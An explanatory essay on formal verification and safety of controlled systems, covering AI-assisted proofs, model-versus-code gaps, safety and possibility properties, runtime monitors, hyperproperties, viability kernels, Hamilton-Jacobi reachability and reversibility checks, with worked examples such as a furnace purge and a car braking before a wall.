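For decades, few projects could afford a full proof. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Most people who modelled their systems settled for model checking, which Helwer estimates gave perhaps 80% of the confidence of a full proof for 20% of the effort. In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still too expensive for most production use.

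In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The work started from fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs but can only sample the possible ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes for all inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of the processor and operating system.

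In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the core cryptography of the Signal messaging app down to machine instructions. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes them as saying that the work took four weeks, while expert teams have historically needed years. Human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also put two old bugs back into the code, and in both cases the agents proved that the result was insecure. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the verified program was a harness for one-to-one messaging, not the app's whole cryptographic library.

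Both companies were describing their own products, and neither result shows what a proof would cost an ordinary engineering team. But the old reason for choosing model checking has weakened. Helwer thinks people can now pay for a decent chance of a proof, though one they won't be able to understand. He doubts that model checking that examines states one by one will stay relevant just because it is easy to understand, and thinks its remaining uses are in testing real programs.

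A model checker can also help explain why a proof failed. If a proof that the tank's level is at most 10 fails, the statement may be false, or it may be true but not inductive. A model checker can determine which by exploring six states.

### The model and the running code

The main objection to all these proofs is that they concern a mathematical model, and the real system may behave differently. For example, researchers have proved the correctness of Raft, a protocol that lets a group of computers keep identical copies of a record even if some of them fail. Yet Lim (2026) reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that the software-testing company Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tested.

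Programmers often depart from a verified design to make it faster. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a typical case in ZooKeeper, which helps computers coordinate. One action is a single indivisible step in the protocol, but the code performs it as several operations that can overlap with others. A model of the protocol omits the states between these operations, so a proof about the model can't rule out failures in those states.

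Proving the implementation as well as the protocol helps, but only for the parts of the system the proof covers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues) found 16 bugs in three systems whose implementations had machine-checked proofs. Summarizing the study, acolyer (2017) notes that none of these bugs were in the protocols, whereas all the unverified systems in the comparison had protocol bugs. Most of the 16 came from wrong assumptions about unverified components, such as the operating system. The comparison is imperfect because the unverified systems had far more users, who had more chances to find bugs.

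Language models can make the mismatch worse when they write the formal model as well as the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, describe how researchers asked Claude to model the Raft implementation in etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned more or less the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little in common with etcd's implementation. Across leading language models, such formal models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

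It is also possible to prove the wrong statement. For example, "at least one door is closed" is true even of an airlock whose doors are welded shut. Kleppmann's argument about invalid proofs doesn't address this problem, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

One way to narrow the gap is to prove properties of the compiled program itself, as Anthropic and DeepMind did. But Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) points out that both projects covered only single-threaded code, which does one thing at a time. A group of computers running Raft does many things at once.

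For such systems, engineers can use *trace validation*. They make the program log its state changes as it runs, then check whether the model allows a path that matches the log. If it doesn't, either the program has a bug or the model is wrong. Kuppe's *Validating System Executions With The TLA+ Tools* lists one such bug in a Raft implementation, where a rounding error let a candidate for leader win without enough votes. With five computers, for instance, half the votes is 2.5, and rounding down to 2 would let two candidates win at once.

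Helwer warns that trace validation is very laborious for programs not designed for it. It can take less work once a team knows the method. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (muratbuffalo, 2025) reports that engineers on a Microsoft project needed about one engineer-week to apply it to a second part of their system, with little help from specialists.

Antithesis combined trace validation with proof for two Raft libraries, one from etcd and one from HashiCorp. Claude Fable 5.2 used the code to write models in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and transitions, and the researchers reviewed the safety properties by hand. They then alternated between model checking, testing the real libraries and attempting proofs, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The researchers fixed these until every test run agreed with the model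 and they could prove Raft's core safety properties, including that no two computers ever apply different commands at the same position in the record.

The proofs apply to the designs with these fixes and workarounds, and only to the features that the researchers chose to model. Antithesis, which sells testing, has published the models and proofs for others to review. The evidence that the code matches the models still comes from tests. Although the proofs cover every path through the models, trace validation covers only logged runs of the program, so another run could still do something that the model doesn't allow.

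## Can a path be wrong when every state on it is valid?

The faulty traffic light that jumps from green to red never shows an invalid colour, and its fault can be understood in two ways. One view is that some constraints apply to paths and can't be reduced to constraints on states. The other is that the description of the state left out too much, and the rule about the path becomes a rule about states once the state records enough of the past. The difference matters in practice because the proof rule for invariants works on sets of states, as do many methods for keeping a machine safe while it runs.

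With his two-part condition, Sakharov seems to favour separate rules for paths. His example is a superconducting magnet. It may be safe at low current and at full current, but the ramp between them is safe only if the rate of the current, the protection systems and the cooling all stay within their rules throughout. Yet he doesn't argue that the two parts are irreducible, and his formula for an interlock contains no path at all:

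$$\chi_{\text{global}}(X, m) = \bigwedge_{j} \chi_j(X, m)$$

Here $X$ is the present state, $m$ is the operating mode, and each $\chi_j$ is 1 if condition $j$ permits the operation. The operation may go ahead only if every $\chi_j$ is 1. The mode can be used in place of the path because it records which stage of the sequence the machine has reached.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) argue more explicitly that labelling individual states safe or unsafe misses violations that depend on a sequence of events. They therefore label whole trajectories.

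### Violations that happen at a moment

Whether a path rule can become a state rule depends on what kind of rule it is. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described one important kind, the *safety property*, in 1977. Informally, it is a requirement that some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give a formal definition. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of executions that meet the requirement. Let $\sigma$ be an execution and $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$,

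$$\exists i \;\; \forall \beta : \;\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where $\beta$ is any way of continuing. In other words, every violation has happened by some identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can undo it.

"The outer door never opens before the pressures match" is a safety property of an airlock. "Everyone who enters the airlock eventually gets out" is not, because someone still inside may get out later, however long they have waited. Alpern and Schneider call this second kind of requirement a *liveness property* and prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property.

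The bad thing that a safety property rules out can be a wrong order of events, not only a bad state. One of their examples is "first come, first served", which a server violates by handling a request while an earlier one is still waiting.

Any safety property can nevertheless become a rule about states. Add to each state a complete record of the states so far, $h_k = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k)$. Every violation shows up in some finite beginning of an execution, so let $B$ be the set of all beginnings that no continuation can repair. The system obeys the original rule exactly when

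$$h_k \notin B \quad \text{for every } k$$

and this is a condition on the enlarged state at each step. The argument settles the dispute for safety properties, at least on paper. A complete record is usually far more than the rule needs, though. A variable that engineers add to the state to record something about the past is a *history variable*, and the practical task is to find a small one.

### The furnace that must be purged

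Gas may leak into a furnace while it is off, and a spark could then cause an explosion. The controller must therefore *purge* the furnace, which means blowing the gas out, before lighting it. Suppose the rule is that the fan must run for five minutes before the igniter fires. (The five minutes are for illustration. A real furnace has to follow the code that applies to it.)

The controller can read whether the fan is on, whether the gas valve is open and whether the igniter is firing. Just before lighting, the fan is on, the valve is shut and the igniter is off, whether the fan started one second ago or five minutes ago. Purged and unpurged starts therefore pass through the same visible states in the same order, but only the purged start is valid.

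A monitor with three states of its own can tell them apart:

| Monitor's state | Purge starts | Five minutes pass | Igniter fires | Fan stops or burner shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpurged | go to "purging" | no change | no transition | no change |
| Purging | no change | go to "purged" | no transition | go to "unpurged" |
| Purged | no change | no change | no change | go to "unpurged" |

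"No transition" means the monitor blocks the step. A failed attempt to light the burner may leave gas behind, so it counts as a shutdown, and the next attempt needs a new purge.

Adding the monitor's state to the furnace's state turns the rule about the path into an ordinary rule about states, "the igniter fires only in the state 'purged'". An engineer can prove this rule with an inductive invariant. If a separate timer measures the five minutes, the monitor needs only one yes-or-no history variable, "purged".

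The designer could also have put a gas sensor in the chamber. An unpurged start is dangerous because of the gas in the chamber at that moment, and the "purged" variable is only indirect evidence that the gas has gone. It would be wrong if, for instance, the fan had been turning behind a closed damper. But a record of the past is useful when nobody can measure the hidden quantity directly, as with the xenon at Chernobyl.

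### Rates and averages

Limits on rates need very little memory. For the regulator that may change the temperature by at most two degrees per step, the state has to include only the previous temperature, and the rule becomes

$$|T_k - T_{k-1}| \leq 2$$

Even this may be unnecessary in a system described by differential equations, because the equations give the rate of change from the present state and control input.

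Prashant and Easwaran use a limit on a vehicle's average speed over a set period as an example of a rule that labels on states cannot capture. Suppose a car's speed is read once a second and may average at most 20 metres per second over any five consecutive readings. One car's last five speeds are 15, 15, 20, 20 and 25, which average 19. Another car's are 25, 20, 20, 20 and 25, which average 22. Both cars may be at the same place and are now travelling at the same speed, but only the second has broken the limit.

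Adding the four previous speeds to the state solves the problem. With $v_k$ for the present speed, the rule is

$$\frac{v_k + v_{k-1} + v_{k-2} + v_{k-3} + v_{k-4}}{5} \leq 20$$

and at each step the controller drops the oldest speed and stores the newest. An average over the whole journey needs only two stored numbers, the distance covered and the time taken.

Prashant and Easwaran instead run the system many times, mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe, and use the results to estimate how likely each state is to lead to a violation. This is useful when nobody knows the system's dynamics. But if the state leaves out past speeds, the two cars above get the same estimate, even though one is already over the limit. Their example therefore shows that this description of the state leaves out needed information, not that the rule can't be reduced to a rule about individual states.

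### What a monitor can enforce by halting the system

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what monitors like the one on the furnace can enforce in general. Schneider's *security automaton* runs alongside a program and receives each step just before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state, it takes the transition and the program goes ahead. Otherwise, it halts the program. For example, an automaton with two states can stop a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The "no file read" state has a transition for every step, but the "file read" state has none for sending.

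Schneider shows that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. It has to judge each run without knowing what other runs the program could have had. It can't wait to see whether a later step will correct the problem, because the program might stop before then. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. In another of his examples, the monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

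There are also safety properties that halting a program can't enforce. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, since the violation happens at an identifiable moment. But time keeps passing after the program halts, so the person goes on waiting. If the limit were ten program steps, halting would enforce it.

Physical plants have the same difficulty, because chemical reactions continue when a computer stops. *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (2009) describes a batch reactor whose computer started a flow of catalyst and then a flow of water. The computer could respond to an abnormal signal after either step by sounding an alarm and stopping the process. When a signal came between the two steps, the computer stopped with the catalyst flowing but no water, and this sequence led to an accident.

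An engineer can't prevent this accident by forbidding the state "catalyst open, water shut", because every normal batch passes through it. The danger is in leaving that state by the wrong transition. The paper's solution is to combine the computer's automaton with a second one that permits only authorised sequences of transitions. The paper presents such rules as being on a different level from the system's behaviour, but the second automaton still has states of its own, much like the furnace monitor. A monitor that could only halt the computer might have caused the same accident, while one that can also insert a step, such as opening the water, can enforce more rules.

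Any monitor also depends on someone identifying the steps correctly. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule works only if the definition of "send" covers them all. Similarly, a furnace monitor connected to the electric igniter can't stop a worker from lighting the furnace with a blowtorch. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's state.

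### Records that are too long or missing

Extra memory can make a system much harder to analyse. A car's speed has 41 possible values if it is a whole number from 0 to 40 metres per second. Including the four previous speeds gives $41^5$ combinations, or about 116 million, and a model checker that visits states one at a time may have to visit a large share of them. Each yes-or-no history variable added can double the number of states.

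Some rules need a record that can grow without limit. Schneider's example is the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires storing a running total. He didn't expect this to matter much in practice, because the security rules that people enforced on real systems needed only modest storage. That is reasonable for a rule like "no sending after reading", but less so for a plant where the relevant past includes years of wear. Engineers may still be able to summarise that past in a few numbers.

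A more serious problem arises when nobody recorded the relevant past. A furnace controller that restarts after a power cut may have no record of whether the last purge finished. The safe choice is to start in the "unpurged" state, which delays the restart by five minutes. Other systems have no safe default this convenient. If the history of a second-hand pressure vessel is lost, an engineer can add a variable for its past overloads but won't know what value to give it.

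Learning programs often face this problem. The video games in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* have a state of 128 bytes of memory, but the program that learns to play them usually receives only the picture on the screen. A picture can show where an object is without showing which way it is moving, so the program needs information from earlier frames. The paper uses a learned model that carries this information forward from step to step. That information works like a history variable, but it is an estimate, so a rule about states is only as reliable as that estimate.

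### Is shutdown always possible?

Some requirements can't be expressed as rules about a recorded past, however complete the record is. *Can we have reachability properties in TLA⁺?* (Helwer, 2026) discusses an example from the software engineer Hillel Wayne: "I can always shut down the computer". A computer with an off switch that nobody uses and a computer with no off switch can both stay on for ever. A complete record of such a run can't show whether the requirement holds, because that depends on what else could have happened.

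*Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) defines "always possibly $P$" as the requirement that, at every point of every execution, some continuation makes $P$ true. Lamport works in linear-time logic, whose formulas describe one execution at a time. No formula in this logic means "always possibly $P$" for every system, but we can write and prove one for a particular system.

To prove that $P$ is always possible, Lamport finds a way to steer the system towards $P$ after any finite history. In his example, two numbers $x$ and $y$ start at zero. Each step changes $x$ by one in either direction or, if $x$ is zero, may change $y$ by one instead. To show that $y = 17$ is always possible, he moves $x$ back to zero and then moves $y$ towards 17. The system doesn't have to take these steps, as long as it always could.

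Helwer describes how a model checker could do the same job. It would first find every state the system can reach, then search backwards along the transitions from the states where $P$ is true. The system can't reach $P$ from any state that this search misses. TLC, a model checker for TLA+, doesn't yet do this. It has an experimental feature that tests only whether the system can ever reach $P$ from a starting state.

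The backward search produces a set of states, so a rule about what is possible can be restated as a rule about states. But to find that set, an engineer has to know every transition the system could make, and a monitor can't get that knowledge from a record of past steps.

Lamport asks whether possibility properties are useful. His example is a user who can press the q key, after which a q may appear on the screen. It seems enough to prove that a q appears if and only if the user presses the key. For shutdown, the requirement would be that every press of the off switch stops the computer within, say, ten seconds. This is a safety property, and a monitor with a clock can detect a violation. It is also more useful to an operator than a guarantee that shutdown might happen.

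He concludes that possibility properties are mainly a check on the model. If a mistake in the model means that nobody can ever press the switch, then "every press stops the computer" is true but worthless. Trying to prove that somebody can always press it exposes the mistake. A requirement that the press be available as the next step in every state is also a safety property.

### Requirements that compare several runs

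Secrecy also depends on runs that didn't happen. Suppose a public screen shows a 1, and a secret number is also 1. This may be a leak or a coincidence, and the run doesn't show which. To tell, we need to know what the screen would have shown if the secret had been 0. The usual formal requirement is *noninterference*, which means that commands from users with access to secrets don't affect what other users observe.

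Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such requirements. Let $T$ be the set of all executions that a system can produce. The system has an ordinary property $P$ if each of its executions is in $P$:

$$T \subseteq P$$

A *hyperproperty* $H$ is a collection of acceptable sets of executions, and the system satisfies it if its whole set is in the collection:

$$T \in H$$

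A requirement that the average response time be less than a second in every run is an ordinary property, while a requirement that the average across all runs be less than a second is a hyperproperty. If nine runs each contain one response of half a second and a tenth contains one of three seconds, the tenth run violates the first requirement, but the runs together meet the second because their overall average is 0.75 seconds. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also includes robustness as a hyperproperty, since checking whether a small disturbance has only a small effect requires comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one.

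Some hyperproperties can still become rules about states through *self-composition*, in which the engineer models two copies of the system side by side and treats each pair of states as a single state. For secrecy, the copies receive different secrets and the same public inputs, and the engineer proves that their public outputs always match. Schneider reports in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* that this technique lets existing TLA tools verify a class of hyperproperties that includes the security conditions he and his colleagues had seen. Self-composition doesn't work for the overall average response time, because a few slow runs can't prove a violation when enough fast ones would bring the average back down.

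Possibility and secrecy properties can also be lost when programmers turn a design into code. They often start with a design that leaves choices open and then settle them, so the code's executions are a subset of the design's. If no execution of the design breaks a safety property, none of the code's will either. But the code may leave out the executions that made shutdown possible, and Wayne notes in his newsletter, Computer Things, that possibility properties don't survive this process in general. Clarkson and Schneider give an example for secrecy. A design may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so an observer can't infer the secret from the set of possible outputs. A program that always outputs the secret bit correctly implements this design but reveals the secret.

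A monitor watching a single run of a system can't compare it with a run that never took place. Schneider explains that monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that a system can break within a single run. A ban on sending messages after reading a file could be such a rule if files are the only source of secrets and messages the only way out, but it would also block messages that contain nothing from the file.

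## Which states are permitted but already too late?

Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall and driving straight at it at $v$ metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second. The driver can't steer around the wall, and the only rule is not to hit it, so the constraint set contains every state with $d \geq 0$.

At 20 metres per second, the car needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. If the driver brakes as hard as possible 50 metres from the wall, the car stops with 10 metres to spare. If the driver does the same at 30 metres, the car still hits the wall two seconds later, at 10 metres per second. A monitor that checks only the distance to the wall detects no problem during those two seconds.

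The general rule follows from the braking time. A car that brakes fully from speed $v$ stops after $v/5$ seconds. Its average speed in that time is $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/10$ metres. The driver can avoid the wall exactly when

$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{10}$$

The states that meet this condition form a *safe set*, a part of the constraint set in which the driver can keep the car forever. A car that is stationary or moving away from the wall is safe at any distance. Because the speed is squared, a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop. Roboticists use the term *inevitable collision states* for permitted states in which the driver can no longer avoid the wall, such as 30 metres away at 20 metres per second. Derajić (2026) works through the same example in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*.

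### Nagumo's condition

The braking formula shows which states are already too late for one car approaching one wall. For other systems, engineers need a way to check that a set is safe without following every trajectory that starts in it. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo found one in 1942. A state that changes continuously can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so engineers need only check that the motion at the boundary never points outwards.

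Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, writes the condition for a set $K$ as

$$\langle p, f(x) \rangle \leq 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in K \text{ and every outward normal } p \text{ at } x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the velocity of the state, and an outward normal $p$ is an arrow pointing straight out of the set. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the angle between two arrows is less than 90 degrees. As *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) points out, the condition restricts the motion only at the boundary. The condition plays the same role for continuous motion as "every step preserves the statement" plays for an inductive invariant. According to Aubin, mathematicians apparently forgot the theorem and rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years.

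The car shows how the test works. If the driver brakes at rate $b$, the distance changes at rate $-v$ and the speed at rate $-b$. On the boundary $d = v^2/10$, the outward arrow is $(-1, v/5)$, meaning less distance and more speed. The inner product is

$$(-1)(-v) + \frac{v}{5}(-b) = v\left(1 - \frac{b}{5}\right)$$

For a moving car, this is zero or less only if $b$ is at least 5, which is the brakes' maximum. So a driver who reaches the boundary can stay in the safe set only by braking fully from then on.

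The constraint set also fails this test. Its boundary is the wall, where the outward arrow is $(-1, 0)$ and the inner product is $v$ regardless of braking.

Nagumo's original theorem applies to systems without a control input. When there is one, *some* available input must meet the condition at each point of the boundary. Disturbances make the test stricter. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which concerns the orientation of spacecraft and similar bodies, extends the theorem to systems with both control inputs and disturbances. Suppose a downhill slope could cancel up to 1 of the car's 5 units of braking. The inner product at the old boundary could then be $v/5$, which is positive, so $d \geq v^2/10$ no longer describes a safe set. The condition must be tightened to $d \geq v^2/8$, and a car at 20 metres per second then needs all of its 50 metres to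 stop.

A driver who obeys only Nagumo's condition may speed towards the boundary and brake hard only on reaching it. Barrier functions prevent this by also limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink.

### The largest safe set

A set is *controlled invariant* if, from every state in it, some choice of inputs keeps the system in it forever. The car has many such sets. One contains only the states in which the car is parked. Another requires $d \geq v^2/8$ even on a level road, which leaves some room for error.

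The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because from any state in the union the controller can use the inputs that work for a set containing that state. The constraint set therefore has a largest controlled invariant subset, called the *viability kernel*. Aubin, who wrote the standard book on viability theory, defines it as the set of states from which at least one trajectory stays within the constraints. For a car approaching the wall, it is the set $d \geq v^2/10$.

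When no formula is available, a computer can find the kernel by elimination. It starts with the whole constraint set, $K_0$, and removes every state from which all actions lead out. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the ones it has just removed, so it checks again:

$$K_{j+1} = \{x \in K_j : \text{some action } u \text{ gives } f(x,u) \in K_j\}$$

If a round removes nothing, what remains is the kernel.

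As a small example, suppose the distance to the wall is a whole number of cells from 0 to 9 and the speed is a whole number of cells per step from 0 to 4. At each step, the driver may keep the speed or change it by one, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if the distance falls below zero. No state with a speed of 0 or 1 is removed. For higher speeds, states are removed as follows.

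| Speed | Distances removed in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Smallest safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

The fourth round removes nothing, so the remaining 40 of the 50 states form the kernel. The last state removed has speed 4 and distance 5. From there, a driver who brakes as hard as possible slows to 3 and reaches distance 2, then slows to 2 and reaches distance 0, and then hits the wall at speed 1.

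A planner that looked only two steps ahead would have accepted that state. Derajić describes this weakness in robots that plan a short stretch of motion at a time. A plan may avoid every obstacle and still end at high speed just in front of one. Looking further ahead takes more computation and only postpones the problem, so he requires each plan to end in a safe set.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

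Elimination gives a yes or no for each state. Engineers often want a number that also shows how much room is left. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation for a system that moves in steps:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

Here $h(s)$ is the current margin, such as the distance to the wall, and $a$ ranges over the available actions. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller acts as well as possible from now on. The kernel contains the states where $V$ is zero or more.

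For the continuously moving car approaching the wall, $V = d - v^2/10$, which is the present distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs for braking. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to brake, so $V$ is 10 metres when the car is 50 metres away and −10 metres when it is 30 metres away.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is the version for continuous motion, and it can include disturbances. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes it as a game between two players. The controller tries to keep the system safe, and an adversary chooses the worst disturbance within stated limits. With $u$ for the control input, $w$ for the disturbance and $T$ for the end of the period considered, the value function satisfies

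$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{w} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w),\; h(x) - V\right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = h(x)$$

Derajić explains how a computer solves this on a grid of states. It starts by setting $V$ equal to the present margin $h$ everywhere, then works backwards in time. At each grid point, it finds the input that raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance and uses it to update $V$ over a short time step. It then lowers any value above $h$ to $h$, because the worst margin on a trajectory can't exceed the margin at its start. When the values stop changing, the states with $V \geq 0$ form the viability kernel for that adversary.

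In Derajić's version, the adversary can react to the controller's present choice but can't foresee later ones. A result that holds against this adversary also holds against ordinary wind, which doesn't react to the controller. However, the controller must give up states that would have been safe in all but the worst weather.

### Why grids run out of room

Every extra state variable multiplies the size of the grid. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) described two aircraft avoiding a collision with three variables and used 81 points for each, giving a grid of 531,441 points. Six variables at the same resolution would need about 282 billion points, or more than a terabyte of memory at four bytes each. The paper's drone model, with 13 variables, would need more than $10^{24}$ points.

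*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit at fewer than six variables, and Derajić puts it at five or six. Even a small problem can take seconds to minutes to solve, and the solution applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers a new obstacle would have to repeat the computation.

Some problems can be reduced to fewer variables. Describing two aircraft at the same height takes six, two position coordinates and a heading for each. But whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, so three variables are enough. Givens and colleagues used this reduction to check results for the six-variable version against an exact grid. The same reduction isn't available for a drone flying among buildings.

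### Invariably safe states on the road

A controller can use any controlled invariant set inside the kernel and get the same protection as from the whole kernel, though with less freedom to move. The easiest choice is to accept only states in which the robot has stopped clear of obstacles, but Derajić notes that every plan would then have to bring the robot almost to a halt.

In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff find a larger set for cars in lanes. They call a state *invariably safe* if the car can go from it to another invariably safe state without a collision. This definition would be circular without a starting point, so they begin with a car standing still in a permitted area behind a stopped vehicle and work backwards to the states from which a car can reach that starting state.

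Computing all these states is still too slow for a moving car, so they settle for two groups that are quick to find. In the first, the car can brake in time. With $\delta$ for the reaction time, $a$ for the car's braking rate, and $v_j$ and $a_j$ for the speed and braking rate of the vehicle ahead, the required gap is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_j^2}{2a_j} + \delta v$$

or zero if this is negative. Take a reaction time of half a second, for illustration. A car at 20 metres per second then needs 50 metres in front of a wall, but only 10 metres behind another car with the same speed and brakes, because that car also needs 40 metres to stop.

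In the second group, the car can swerve into the next lane and still have a safe gap there. At high speeds, swerving usually takes less distance than braking. The two groups leave out some safe states, because the last possible escape may require braking and steering together. In return, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of other road users.

The method also gives a *time-to-react*, the longest a car can continue on its present course and still be able to avoid a collision. For the car 50 metres from the wall, this is half a second, ignoring the driver's reaction time.

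These guarantees depend on assumptions about other drivers, such as that they don't reverse in their lane or speed up while being overtaken. Pek and Althoff argue that if another driver breaks the rules by cutting in, the self-driving car is not accountable for the collision. Even if that is right, the passengers are still in a crash. Pek and Althoff are more cautious about what the car can't see. They assume there is a stationary obstacle at the edge of the sensors' view, so the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

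### Learning the value function

A neural network can estimate $V$ without a grid. DeepReach, a widely used method, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. It can handle more variables than a grid can, but *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach needs a lot of data to locate the boundary of the safe set in complex systems.

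Errors matter most at that boundary. For a car 39 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the true value is −1 metre. If a network overestimates this value by 2 metres, it gives +1 metre, and the controller treats the car as safe when it can no longer avoid the wall.

Derajić's network design recovers part of the guarantee. The network learns only the correction, such as the braking distance, which is then subtracted from the measured distance to the obstacle. Because the correction can't be negative, the network can never classify a state inside a known obstacle as safe, however badly it has learned. But if it estimates the braking distance at 25 metres instead of 40, it will still classify a car 30 metres from the obstacle as safe. The guarantee therefore covers collisions, but not states in which a collision has become inevitable.

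Givens and colleagues bias training towards caution. Their method, ConDR, aims for a small safety margin and penalises optimistic errors more heavily than pessimistic ones, whereas DeepReach penalises both equally. In the six-variable aircraft problem, ConDR classified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach.

Each network then took over the controls whenever it classified a state as unsafe. Every simulated flight began in a state that the exact solution had shown to be safe. Against an adversary that had learned to cause collisions, 16% of flights with no safety system ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. An exact value function should have prevented practically all of these collisions. ConDR's proof applies to the exact solution of the equation its network is trained to solve, and the collisions show how far a trained network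 can fall short of that solution.

Too much caution can also be dangerous. Without the parts of the training that keep ConDR from being needlessly pessimistic, the network classified every state as unsafe, so it was always in control. In a three-variable test, collisions rose to 35%, about twice the rate with no safety system, presumably because the network's values gave it little indication of which way to turn.

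Another approach is to search for the network's mistakes and retrain it on them. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, using a search that gives probabilistic results, and reported no safety violations in simulated or real autonomous racing. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a network that takes more than 16,000 sensor inputs, too many for any grid to handle, and works on a physical model car. But these results come from test drives, which don't show whether the network is right about states the car never entered.

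### Can the system go back?

All these methods start from a known constraint set, but sometimes nobody can write one down. For example, a robot crossing rough ground at speed may tip over or break a motor, and the exact conditions for these failures may be too complicated to state, even if a simulator can reproduce the failures.

Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, use reversibility as a substitute for a safety oracle. They assume that no sequence of actions leads from an unsafe state back to a safe one. So if the robot can return from a new state to one already known to be safe, the new state must be safe too. Using reversibility as a guide to safe behaviour is an older idea, and they cite *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, a 2007 paper by Kruusmaa and colleagues.

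The program simulates each proposed action and searches for a way back to the previous state. If it finds one, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the program tries another action, and after too many failures it gives up.

Pflueger and Everett tested their check on a simulated cart that must balance a pole and earns more reward for letting it lean. An ordinary learning program let the pole lean too far in 77% of training episodes, and a program that had to learn which actions were reversible let it lean too far in 35%. With the check, the pole never leaned too far, and the final reward was about the same as without it. However, the simulation ended each episode as soon as the pole leaned too far, so the assumption that failure is permanent was true by design.

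The check also rejects some safe actions. In another simulation with 15 obstacles and up to three million checks, it never accepted an unsafe action but rejected about 264,000 safe ones. Allowing the robot to return less exactly to its previous state cut these false rejections to about 28,000. But a looser tolerance makes the check more likely to accept an unsafe action, because a state close to a safe one may be unsafe.

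In the example of the car and the wall, the test gives the right answers if the car can reverse. From 50 metres, the driver can stop, back up and regain the earlier position and speed, but from 30 metres the car can't stop before hitting the wall. But on a road where reversing is forbidden, the car can never return to an earlier position, so the test rejects every forward movement, including safe ones.

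The test also wrongly accepts violations that are not permanent. It accepts speeding, because a driver who breaks the speed limit can slow down again. It would also accept a scrape that leaves the car able to drive back to where it was, unless the simulator's state includes the damage.

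## How does a barrier function keep a system inside its safe set?

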